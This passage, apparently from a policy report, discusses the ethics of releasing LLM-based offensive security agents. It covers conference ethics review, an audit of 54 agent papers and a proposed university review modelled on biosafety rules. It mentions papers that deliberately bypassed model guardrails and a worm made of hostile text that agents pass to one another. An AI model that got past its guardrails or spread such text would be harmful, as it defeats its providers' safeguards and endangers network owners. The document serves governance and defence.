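Re-testing is the most useful form of upkeep, and it can be cheap. The 2025 version of Cochise averaged $23.16 per run in model fees, and Happe and Cito report typical costs of about $2 with Gemini 3 Flash. The practice network needs a computer with 48 to 64 gigabytes of memory, and someone has to set it up and study the results. A group could repeat the test once a year and whenever a much stronger model appears, using the original harness so that the results are comparable. Each round should include at least one open-weight model.

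Publishing the results can also help attackers, because a ranking of models shows them which one to use. If performance jumps, the group should first tell the model's provider and the defenders it notified before the original release. It can then publish the overall change without the settings that worked best.

Warnings are easy to add but have little effect on anyone who intends harm. The Cochise page has a warning to attack only systems that users own or have written permission to test, which may prevent an honest mistake by a student. A dated notice that a new model has bypassed one of the safeguards would be more informative, because honest users could then isolate the agent better. The page should also give a contact for anyone investigating an attack, so that the group hears about misuse.

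If the agent becomes too dangerous, the group can stop updating it or withdraw the repository. Withdrawing it makes the code harder for casual users to find and ends updates, but does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, modified or built into other projects.

Academic archiving makes recall harder still. Every released version of Cochise goes automatically to Zenodo, a public research archive designed to preserve files permanently. A separate reproducibility report, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), has its own package there. If Happe and Cito deleted their GitHub repository, anyone could still download the code from the archive. These copies are useful because other researchers need to find the exact version behind a published result. A group that may want to withdraw an agent should therefore turn off automatic archiving before the first release and deposit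 the sensitive files under restricted access, with a public record that they exist.

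## Passing conference ethics review

A conference is often the first body outside the university to ask researchers to justify releasing an agent. Reviewers can ask who might misuse the agent, whom the researchers warned and why the code is public. The conference can reject the paper if the answers are poor.

### Who flags a paper and who decides

Ordinary reviewers usually decide whether a paper gets an ethics review. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, examines this process at four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS). It draws on 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with 20 researchers, including former chairs of the conferences and their ethics committees.

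At USENIX Security, S&P and NDSS, a reviewer who sees an ethical problem flags the paper on the review form. One or two members of a research ethics committee then read the paper, ask the authors questions through the submission system and make a recommendation. The committee cannot formally reject the paper, because the conference's chairs make that decision. CCS has no central ethics committee and relies on its track chairs, who manage the reviews in each research field. Chairs have occasionally accepted a disputed paper but printed a statement about its ethics on the first page.

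A paper can fail for purely formal reasons. USENIX Security made an ethics section compulsory in 2025 and, as a result, rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they had no such section. For 2026, USENIX warns that the chairs may reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly titled.

Other rejections concern what the authors did. USENIX may reject a paper whose authors found a vulnerability and did not report it before submission, unless they give a convincing reason for the delay. The researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed generally saw rejection as a last resort, and distinguished problems that authors can still repair during review, such as an unreported flaw, from those they cannot, such as the mistreatment of a participant. By the same reasoning, a group that forgot to tell a model provider about a guardrail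 bypass can still do so, but a group that has already published a dangerous harness can do little to undo the release.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has a similar process. Reviewers, and the area chairs who each oversee a set of papers, can flag a submission for separate volunteer ethics reviewers. These volunteers describe the risks and recommend changes, and the authors see the comments and can reply. In 2026 each volunteer took up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July, according to the conference's call for reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026).

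Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs can in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. Such rejections are rare, and in past cases the authors received guidance and an invitation to resubmit. Ordinary reviewers can also mark a paper down if they find its ethics statement evasive, because the scoring scale gives "unaddressed ethical considerations" as an example of a reason for the lowest score.

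### The Menlo principles and the 2026 security rules

Most leading security conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, a 2012 US statement of ethical principles for research on information and communication technology. Its four principles adapt those of medical research ethics.

- **Respect for persons** means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, usually by asking for their consent. It applies when an agent runs on a network that real people use.
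- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm where possible and weighing the remaining harm against the benefits. For an agent, the harm includes what strangers might do with a released copy.
- **Justice** concerns who carries the risks and who gains. A public harness might help large companies test their networks while exposing small organisations that are slow to repair flaws.
- **Respect for law and public interest** means obeying the law and being open and accountable about the research.

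None of the four conferences mentioned the Menlo Report in a call for papers until S&P did in 2022, a decade after the report was published. Some of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed thought it was too tied to the problems of its time to be of much practical use. The conferences have since added more specific rules. The table combines Happe and Cito's comparison of the 2026 rules with Hantke and colleagues' findings on who handles ethics reviews.

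| Rule | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| Analysis of everyone affected | Required | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Steps to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
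| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Ethics board decision | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Who reviews the ethics | Ethics committee | Ethics committee | Track chairs | Ethics committee |

"Conditional" covers rules that apply only to some papers and steps that a conference encourages but doesn't require. None of the four conferences requires every paper to discuss misuse, although an honest account of an offensive agent's harms would almost certainly cover it.

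USENIX has the most detailed ethics guidelines. A paper at ACM CCS needs an ethics section only if it raises ethical concerns, for example because it involves people, user data or real vulnerabilities. In that case, the conference's template refers authors to USENIX's policy.

USENIX expects authors to identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone the research or its publication might affect. Authors must explain the effects on each group, the steps they took to reduce harm and any harm that remains. They must also justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it. They may use another method of ethical analysis if they explain why.

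Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, show how to begin by listing stakeholders. One of their examples is a tool that looks for flaws in the networking software of small devices such as sensors. Its stakeholders include the people who maintain that software and those who use the devices, but also the researchers, who may face legal trouble, and adversaries, who could run the tool on other products. Much the same list would suit an offensive agent, plus the companies whose models it uses.

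Under USENIX's guidelines, IRB approval is not enough on its own. Authors also cannot rely on the precedent of similar research, since the balance of benefits and harms may have changed. This weakens a common defence of offensive agents, that previous ones were also open. USENIX also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then merely advise later researchers on how to avoid it. It recognises that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

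The rules change often, so a group preparing a paper for 2027 should work from that year's call. Half of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed complained that even a single conference changes its guidelines from year to year. S&P's compulsory section is one such change. Hantke and colleagues, who collected calls up to 2025, describe USENIX Security as the only one of the four conferences to have one.

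### NeurIPS and other machine-learning conferences

Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should consider whether others could use their technology to injure people, create security weaknesses or deceive. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should also add safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct. The code also prohibits work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this wording might cover almost any offensive security agent, so authors should explain how their design and release plan support authorised testing.

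NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist. For question 11, they must answer yes, no or not applicable to whether they have safeguards for releasing any model that carries a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS acknowledges in its guidelines that effective safeguards are difficult and asks for a "best faith effort". It automatically rejects papers without the checklist, but states in the template that answering "no" is generally not a reason to reject.

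The question suits agents poorly because it concerns models and, in its guidance, datasets. A group that wrote a harness for someone else's model could answer "not applicable" and be literally correct, even if the harness turned a harmless model into a capable attacker. A more useful answer would name the harness, state who can get it and list the safeguards that a user could remove. Authors can also discuss misuse under Question 10, which covers the wider effects of the research and gives gated release and monitoring for misuse as examples of possible responses.

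NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harm, so a frank answer should not count against the authors.

ICML and ICLR, the other two leading machine-learning conferences, require less. ICML has required a short impact statement since 2024, but it provides a stock sentence for authors who see nothing specific to highlight. ICLR has a code of ethics and encourages but does not require an ethics statement. A group with a risky agent should write a full statement for either conference, because a reviewer may flag the paper with or without one.

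### Sharing code while limiting misuse

USENIX's rules place competing demands on researchers who submit a paper about an offensive agent. They must make their artefacts available at submission and list everything reviewers need to evaluate the paper in an appendix called "Open Science". If the paper's main contribution is an agent, that list will include the harness. But a separate ethics appendix must explain what the researchers did to reduce harm, and keeping the harness private may be the most effective step.

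USENIX allows exceptions to artefact sharing. Its examples include licence restrictions, harm to participants and the need to keep attack methods from being used "before defenses are deployed". Authors must explain the omission in the paper, and reviewers decide whether the explanation is good enough. If it isn't, USENIX's call for artifacts requires authors to share the artefacts or have the paper dropped. USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy* warns that papers that don't comply can be rejected even after conditional acceptance.

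The exception for attack methods suits a general agent less well than a single vulnerability, because a general agent has no patch after which its code could be published. If the authors write only that their harness is dangerous, reviewers may reasonably ask whether the authors ever intend to share it. The authors could give a stronger explanation by naming the defence they are waiting for, or by setting a date on which they will reconsider.

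Authors can usually satisfy both rules by publishing some artefacts and restricting access to others. USENIX lets them put sensitive files in a permanent archive with restricted access and requires them to publish the rest. A group with a network-testing agent might publish the test network, the scripts that score each run and a summary of the results, and restrict the harness, prompts and full logs. USENIX treats restricting harmless files as a violation and can withdraw its acceptance of the paper.

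Reviewers still need to check the claims, so authors can give them an anonymous link to the restricted files. If even that seems too risky, CCS encourages partial, synthetic or redacted artefacts that let reviewers judge the method.

After acceptance, USENIX's artefact committee can test whether a private harness works and reproduces the paper's results. Its members must keep the files confidential and may not keep copies. The check is voluntary, but it is especially valuable for a gated agent because it gives outsiders independent confirmation of the results without making the code public.

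Authors should explain these arrangements when they submit the paper. Acceptance normally requires that whatever they provided at submission stay publicly available, so a group that shares its harness without mentioning any restriction may unintentionally commit to publishing it. USENIX advises authors who are unsure to ask the chairs before submitting.

USENIX requires artefacts to be placed in an archive that supports permanent access and does not accept GitHub as their final location, so a full release is hard to withdraw. If the group restricts access to the deposit instead, it can at least stop approving new requests.

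NeurIPS creates less of a conflict because it does not require authors to release code. It expects some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, but access to a hosted system can be enough.

### What 54 papers reported

Happe and Cito's audit shows how far authors were from meeting the new rules. They looked for papers published between 2023 and 2026 whose main contribution was an agent that used a language model to choose and carry out attacks, and whose authors had tested that agent. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits.

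In June 2026, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, an index of published research, and found 215 papers, of which 35 met the criteria. Many papers in the field exist only as preprints, so the researchers also screened 186 papers that cited either of two influential early studies. This added 19, for a total of 54.

They scored each paper on eleven dimensions. They took ten from the Menlo principles and the conferences' rules and added one about future models. The table shows the nine that use a simple scale.

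| Did the paper report this? | Fully | Partly | No | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | 20 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Stakeholders and benefits | 30 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighing of harms and benefits | 4 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Dual use | 19 | 12 | 23 | 0 |
| Effect of future models | 2 | 7 | 45 | 0 |
| Protection of the experiment | 18 | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Ethics board review | 0 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
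| Disclosure of new vulnerabilities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Advice for defenders | 4 | 13 | 37 | 0 |

The other two dimensions concern guardrail bypasses and the release of code. Nine papers described deliberately bypassing a model's guardrails, and none mentioned telling the provider. Another three used a model because its guardrails were weaker. Twenty-one papers (39%) released their code, and six more printed the attack prompts without releasing all the code. Only four (7%) stated that code was withheld or gated for security reasons. The remaining 23 did not discuss whether code was available.

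The main finding is that 31 of the 54 papers (57%) recognised that others could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Countermeasures included reporting a vulnerability or guardrail bypass to the company concerned, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Four of the eight papers qualified only because they withheld their code or restricted access to it.

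Eight papers offered a countermeasure, or 17 if general security advice, such as keeping software up to date, is included. Even with that advice included, 15 of the 31 papers that recognised the danger offered no countermeasure.

Happe and Cito also tried a much more generous count, assuming that every group that said nothing about its code had withheld it for safety, and that every group that protected its own laboratory had understood the risk of misuse. On this count, 52 papers counted as recognising the danger and 38 as doing something about it. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how charitably one interprets silence, but some gap remains either way.

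Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to recognise dual use (70% of 27, compared with 44% of the rest). The 19 papers from the preprint search were more likely to discuss ethics than the 35 from Scopus, and more likely to release code or prompts (68% against 40%). The differences between the preprint and Scopus papers were not statistically significant, but they do not support the idea that preprint authors care less about ethics.

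Happe scored all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, scored the same papers, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement. This should have caught many careless errors, but the models used the same codebook, so they could not correct a questionable definition in it. Happe and Cito had also written one of the two early studies, so Happe was scoring at least one of their own papers.

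### Why silence in a paper is weak evidence

The audit measures what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. A group might have emailed a model provider about a bypass and not thought it worth mentioning. Some of the 23 papers that did not discuss code availability may come from groups that withheld their code for safety, while others may have a public repository they do not mention. The 39% figure for released code is therefore a minimum. Happe and Cito describe an absent item as a reporting gap and do not judge the authors' conduct.

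Most of the papers also appeared before the 2026 rules, under which USENIX and S&P began requiring a separate ethics section. Only 20 had such a section, but many of the others would presumably have added one if a conference had asked for it.

A paper's omissions are stronger evidence on some points than on others. A sentence about notifying a model provider is easy to write and makes a research group look responsible, so groups that sent a notice had good reason to mention it. None of the nine papers with a bypass did, which suggests that most of the groups probably sent no notice. Silence about why a group did not release its code is much harder to interpret, because the code may simply have been untidy or unfinished.

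A paper can also mislead by promising access to qualified researchers when nobody has set up a way to apply. Happe and Cito similarly expect the gap between recognizing risks and acting on them to persist under the new rules, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing stakeholders and possible harms. They recommend that conferences ask authors directly how they will prevent misuse and what harm they are prepared to accept.

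### What ethics committees miss

Hantke and colleagues found broad support for ethics committees, but also several weaknesses that matter for research on agents. A committee normally sees only the papers that reviewers flag, and a reviewer who concentrates on the technical work may overlook the ethics. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of the other papers. A conference could send every paper on offensive agents to the committee, using the topics that authors already have to declare to identify them.

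Committees also get involved only after the research is finished. Three junior researchers wanted to consult one earlier, but at least four senior interviewees thought the committees lacked the time. One conference had offered early consultations but dropped them because few people used them. An interviewee suspected that the authors who most needed advice had not realised that their work raised an ethical question.

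Conferences do not always agree on whether a paper is ethically acceptable. One interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds. A rejected paper may therefore be published elsewhere, although two interviewees argued that publication in a lesser venue would bring its authors little credit.

More than half of the interviewees said that writing a compulsory ethics section helped them think about their research, but two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. A senior researcher compared the requirement to overly strict password rules, which lead people to reuse weak passwords.

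Adding outside ethics experts to the committees was among the most popular proposals, with an average rating of 4.6 out of 5. USENIX Security had already paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025, and two interviewees said the pairing worked well. A badge for papers with exceptional ethics statements scored only 2.45, largely because the interviewees doubted that anyone could award it fairly.

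These ratings come from 20 people who were probably more interested in ethics than their peers. More than half were based in the United States, and Hantke and colleagues told them to ignore practical constraints. So the interviews are better evidence of how review can go wrong than of how often it does.

Ethics-related terms appeared in 22.3% of 2024 papers at the four conferences, according to a separate count that covers far more of the field. In Happe and Cito's audit, 68% of papers discussed ethics. The two studies used different methods, but the comparison suggests that researchers who build offensive agents already write about ethics more than most security researchers do, although their papers tend to lack evidence that they acted on ethical concerns.

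### A weak and a strong ethics statement

Happe and Cito turned the conferences' rules into a checklist for authors. Under it, authors should include a titled section, identify the stakeholders, weigh harms and benefits, describe the steps taken to reduce harm, and give realistic examples of misuse. Where relevant, they should also report any ethics board review and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Happe and Cito added items on the effect of future models, the reporting of guardrail bypasses, and advice for defenders.

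Suppose a university group has built an agent that searches networks for default passwords and known flaws. A weak statement might read as follows.

> We ran all experiments in an isolated environment. Like any security tool, our agent could be misused, but we believe it will mainly help defenders. Similar tools are already available. We release our code to support reproducible research and ask everyone to use it responsibly.

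This version mentions dual use and one control, about as much as many of the audited papers offered. It does not identify the likely attacker, compare the agent with the "similar tools" or describe anything that would hinder misuse. A stronger version, with details invented for illustration, could still fit on the one page USENIX allows.

> Our agent looks for default passwords and known flaws, then tries to exploit them. It could affect the owners and users of the networks it attacks, software makers, model providers, the students who ran our tests, and criminals who obtain a copy. We tested it only on 20 virtual machines that we own. An external firewall blocked every connection except the one to the model provider, and a second person could stop any run. Our ethics board confirmed that the study did not need its approval. The most likely misuse is an attack on a small organisation by someone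 who could not carry it out unaided. With the same model, our harness took over 14 machines and the best public harness took over six, so releasing ours could add risk. Stronger models may increase that risk, so we will repeat the test every year, including with an open-weight model. The agent found no new vulnerabilities, but our prompts got one model to perform tasks it had refused, and we reported this to its provider 60 days before submission. We did the study because defenders did not know how well such agents worked on networks like theirs. We publish our findings because network owners can fix most of the weaknesses quickly, and we also release the test network, scoring scripts and summary results. An appendix describes the traces the agent leaves and the settings that stopped it. The harness, prompts and full logs are in a restricted archive. We withhold the harness because we think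 a public copy would currently help attackers more than defenders, and we will reconsider public release after one year. Reviewers have anonymous access to the archive, and our university will answer requests from other researchers within 30 days. A skilled programmer could still rebuild the agent from this paper, and a recipient could leak it.

Reviewers can check the second statement by opening the restricted archive, comparing the counts of 14 and six machines with the paper's results, and asking to see the notice to the provider. The statement also covers what the precautions will not prevent, as USENIX requires, and gives separate reasons for doing the research and for publishing it.

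A strong ethics statement can also support releasing the harness. If the best public harness had also taken over 14 machines, the group could reasonably have released its own and cited that comparison. It would still have needed to report the guardrail bypass and advise defenders, because those duties apply whether or not the code is public.

The group should draft the statement before the experiments begin. If it first considers notifying a provider at the deadline, it cannot truthfully write that it did so 60 days before submission.

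### When the code is public before the review

Even a careful ethics review may come too late to affect the release. USENIX and NeurIPS let authors post a preprint during review. For the second cycle of USENIX Security 2026, authors had to submit by 5 February and learned the outcome on 14 May. A harness uploaded with a preprint at submission could therefore have been public for 14 weeks before the authors learned the conference's decision.

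USENIX's sharing rule can make the problem worse. The rule requires artefacts at submission to encourage open science, but authors who comply by sharing a public link release their code before any reviewer has considered whether they should. A group with a risky agent can avoid this by giving reviewers restricted access and posting the preprint without the harness. The group can then use the reviewers' comments when deciding whether to release the code.

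A conference that accepts such a paper can still print a warning on the first page. But one researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues pointed out that the warning does not appear on the preprint, which may be the version people read.

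## Deciding whether universities need a dual-use review of agents

Conferences act too late to stop researchers from uploading code, and an institutional review board (IRB) does not consider how strangers might use it. Only a research group's university or funders could impose a binding review before release. US universities already have such a review in the life sciences for research on dangerous microbes and toxins, which official documents also call "agents".

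### From lists of pathogens to a funding ban

In 2001, researchers altered mousepox, a virus that infects mice, and produced a strain that could defeat vaccines. Some scientists worried that terrorists could use the same techniques on smallpox, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025), Gillum, Knight and Vogel trace today's oversight to a 2004 report that proposed reviewing such "experiments of concern". Federal policies followed in 2012, 2014 and 2017.

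Those early policies relied on lists. Under the 2014 policy, a university needed a review committee if it did federally funded work with any of 15 named pathogens and toxins. A project raised concern if it used one of them in a listed type of experiment, such as making the Ebola virus more harmful. Under a separate process created in 2017, the funding department further reviewed proposals to strengthen potential pandemic pathogens.

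In May 2024, the United States Government (2024) merged these policies into one with two categories, the higher of which covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The new policy's guidance on computational models was voluntary, so a university could choose whether to review software that helps design a pathogen. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University called the policy a strong step towards preventing accidents and misuse. COGR, an association of research institutions, objected that it vastly expanded the list of pathogens and experiments and placed substantial new burdens on universities.

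The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order that month required officials to revise or replace it. The order also halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. The pause affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

The replacement, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026, drops the lists. It applies to research on any pathogen or toxin that could lead to one of seven outcomes:

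- making it more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating one that has died out

The research must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example to public health, farming or the economy. If it aims at one of the seven outcomes, achieves one or has a substantial risk of achieving one, no federal agency may fund it. If it only has the potential to achieve one, an agency may fund it after an outside review confirms that the ban does not cover it.

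### What a biologist has to do

Suppose a virologist wants to study why a strain of flu infects birds but not people. Before applying for federal money, the virologist must state in writing whether the project might fall under either definition. The test is whether experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

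If the project might qualify, the virologist and a university committee weigh its risks and benefits before submitting the proposal. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and the government encourages universities to include someone from the local community. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate.

If the funder is interested, the virologist and the committee write a fuller assessment and a mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that it does not produce the forbidden result. It can also restrict access to the laboratory, strengthen computer security and commit the researchers to warning a journal before they submit a paper. A single federal review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable, and the funder decides.

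The committee checks the project at least once a year after that. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result, the virologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no concern. After a violation, both the researcher and the university can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

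Purely computational research remains outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies if a project plans to make a pathogen designed on a computer. A university could therefore publish a pathogen-designing AI agent without this review, but a laboratory would need the review to get federal money to make one of the designs. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous projects.

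The new system is only partly in place. The government was due to set up the federal review body by 18 October 2026 and issue guidance for universities by 17 November, but it does not appear to have announced that it met either deadline. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, keeps projects already on hold paused until both the body and the guidance exist. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

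### How well the review has worked

The best evidence comes from the older system. Between 2018 and July 2025, NIH referred four projects for the extra review of potential pandemic pathogens. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. The reviewers therefore influenced all four projects, but four cases are too few to tell whether they chose the right projects or made anyone safer.

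Less is known about the ordinary committees. NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the older dual-use policies. GAO found that health agencies told other parts of the government about the risks they had identified and the precautions they had required, but did not regularly publish this information, and it recommended that they share more of it. A similar recommendation from 2023 had not been carried out by December 2025.

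Accidents that review prevented are also hard to count. In the sources it examined, GAO found no illness or outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research, though some raised the possibility that COVID-19 had. The lack of confirmed cases could mean that review works, that the danger was small or that investigators cannot establish what happened.

In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss the policy that was about to take effect. The participants supported its goals but complained of vague terms, missing federal guidance and extra work without extra money. One said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". They also worried that research might move to places with fewer rules, because the policy covered only federally funded work. The organisers had invited the participants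 and the policy was not yet in force, so the workshop shows only what these practitioners expected to go wrong.

Replacing the lists with broad outcomes may not have made the rules clearer. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the new policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. The paused tuberculosis projects are awkward for the policy's supporters, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

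### A draft rule for agents

Happe and colleagues suggest a separate review of offensive agents, with oversight similar to biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous microbes. If a system can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, for example, they think researchers should test it only in isolation and not publish it openly. They do not define which other agents would need review, which is the hardest part of the rule to write.

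Some of the seven biological outcomes have close equivalents in software. An agent can spread from machine to machine, attack new kinds of computer or evade detection. But "making it more harmful" would describe almost any improvement to an offensive harness, and a user can make the harness more harmful after release by choosing a stronger model. A list of named agents would be no better, since a developer could quickly publish a modified version that isn't on the list.

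A narrower trigger could combine a few abilities with the likelihood test from biology:

A group must seek review if its agent meets two conditions. First, experts would see a non-trivial chance that the agent will break into computer systems, copy itself to other machines, or make dangerous biological or chemical materials without a person approving each step. Second, the likely harm to outsiders from an escape or a release is serious.

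The table sets out how the other parts might transfer.

| Part | Life sciences, 2026 policy | Draft rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Written statement before applying for money | One-page statement before the first test |
| Committee | At least five people with life-science expertise | Two security engineers, a machine-learning researcher, a network defender and someone from outside the university |
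| Mitigation plan | Changes to the experiment, plus security and communication | Containment during tests, then a decision on each artefact |
| Outside review | One federal body, normally within 90 days | A panel shared by several universities, for the most dangerous agents only |
| Follow-up | At least once a year | Once a year, and when a much stronger model appears |
| Penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | The funder withholds the rest of the grant |

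A biologist on a review committee can use established knowledge about a pathogen to judge a proposal. A committee reviewing agents has less established knowledge to draw on, so it should ask for test results wherever possible, including a comparison with the best public harness.

Even experts may disagree about those results. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience recalled a study with Microsoft showing that AI tools could alter protein designs enough to get past some of the manufacturers' checks on DNA orders. Before publication, reviewers disagreed widely about the risk. The most cautious tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

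The company EvolutionaryScale asked outside experts to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks from its protein model ESM-3, and they reached agreement fairly quickly. A committee for agents could focus on the same kind of risks and decide by majority vote, with written reasons, so that its most anxious member doesn't in effect have a veto.

The committee would have to review each project twice, once before the first test to check whether the agent could escape, and again before any artefact left the group to decide what to publish, withhold or share. A single review at the funding stage would be too early, because nobody would know how well the agent worked, and the strongest model it would use might not exist yet. Reviewing only before publication would be too late to prevent accidents during the experiment.

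The review also has to be quick. If another group is likely to publish an equivalent agent within two weeks, a 90-day review will probably finish too late to matter. A committee could aim to answer within ten working days and take longer only if the agent clearly outperformed public tools.

### A shopping agent, ARTEMIS and the Toronto worm

Three cases show what the draft rule would catch.

| Question | Shopping agent | ARTEMIS | Toronto worm |
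|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a listed ability? | Not by design | Yes, it breaks into systems | Yes, it breaks into systems and copies itself |
| Review before testing? | No | Yes, because it ran on a live network | Yes, with an outside check of containment |
| Review before release? | No | Yes | Yes, including the paper |
| Probable result | The group publishes everything | Gated access for a fixed period, or full release if public tools are equally good | The group publishes the finding and withholds the code |

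Someone could use the shopping agent's code to test stolen credit cards or buy up scarce medicine, even though a committee looking at the agent's purpose would easily clear it. Adding fraud to the rule's list of abilities would subject the agent to review, along with every other agent that can fill in a payment form. The draft rule leaves fraud off the list, which lets some fraud through but keeps ordinary web agents out of review.

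General-purpose agents are a more serious problem. Hermes, the open-source agent used against Thailand's finance ministry, is an everyday assistant that can run commands. Experts might well expect such an agent to be capable of breaking into a computer when it uses a strong model, and the same is true of many coding agents. Read literally, the rule would require much of a computer science department to submit its work to the committee. If the committee reviewed only agents built for attacks, it would miss the kind of agent that attackers have used most visibly. A workable compromise is to review a general agent only if the group adds attack tools, trains it for attacks or finds in tests that it is better at attacks than public agents.

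ARTEMIS, Stanford's penetration-testing agent, would clearly need a review. Stanford already supervised its test closely, so another check before the experiment would probably have changed little. A committee could have made a difference to the decision whether to release the code, provided it judged ARTEMIS by its performance on the live network rather than on the Cybench puzzles.

The rule would also cover penetration-testing agents far weaker than ARTEMIS. To avoid fully reviewing each one, the chair could clear any agent that ran on a sealed network and performed no better than a public harness. This would apply to a well-known tool that a student rebuilt for a thesis, but not to the first agent of its kind.

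The rule works best for the Toronto worm. A committee would have examined the worm's containment before the first run and the paper's level of detail before the preprint was posted. A rule that covered only publicly released software would have missed the worm, because the researchers never planned to publish the code. But an outright ban like the one for dangerous pathogens would have prevented the study, and defenders would not have learned from it what traces such a worm leaves.

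The rule's wording still leaves a gap. Zha and Wang's worm is hostile text that one agent passes to another. No agent in that study copies itself to a new machine, so the rule might not cover the worm, even though such an attack could spread widely. The committee could extend the rule to text that makes agents pass it on, but it would probably have to make similar changes every year.

### Arguments for and against mandatory review

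Supporters of mandatory review argue that a second opinion is worth some delay, because a group can publish withheld code later but cannot recall an agent once it is released. Opponents can point out that delay may also do permanent harm. Suppose a hospital could have used the agent in March to find a weak password, and someone broke in in April. Releasing the agent in June would not undo the break-in.

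How much review protects people and how much it hinders defenders both depend on how long an equivalent agent would take to appear. If others will soon publish one, review protects few people and hinders defenders little, since they can use the other version. If the agent is hard to replicate, review protects more people but also hinders defenders more. The case for review is therefore strongest for agents that are hard to replicate and help attackers more than defenders, and weak for the many agents that anyone could rebuild in a week.

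Another argument for review is that no existing body is responsible for weighing misuse before release. Researchers largely make that decision themselves, and they gain attention and citations from publishing. Happe and Cito's audit found that many researchers report no specific precautions even when they recognise the danger of misuse. Opponents can reply that most of the audited papers predate the conferences' 2026 rules, which may improve matters without another committee. But those rules apply too late to stop an upload.

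The worm can be used to argue for or against mandatory review. Its developers had to design their own precautions with the help of several university offices, and Guan and colleagues call for common standards for offensive AI research, including safe places to run tests. An opponent of mandatory review could cite the precautions as evidence that conscientious researchers do not need it. However, the group worked at a large university and had good contacts in government. A group without those advantages would have had more trouble devising the same precautions, and a less careful group could have skipped them.

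The strongest objection is that others will build dangerous agents anyway. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits how many people can misuse a published method, but Happe and colleagues point out that anyone can start using an existing language model at very little cost. Biology also has legal controls on the materials themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the United States has no enforceable federal biosafety law, with the partial exception of the programme for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Someone who reads a paper about one of those pathogens must join the programme to obtain it legally, but a downloaded agent harness can be run with only a computer and a model.

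This makes review of agents less effective than review of pathogens, but not useless. As Incalmo showed, a university can sometimes supply an ability that most attackers do not yet have. To justify a review, a university has to show that its own releases sometimes add enough harm to be worth the effort of reviewing them, even if the review cannot prevent all misuse.

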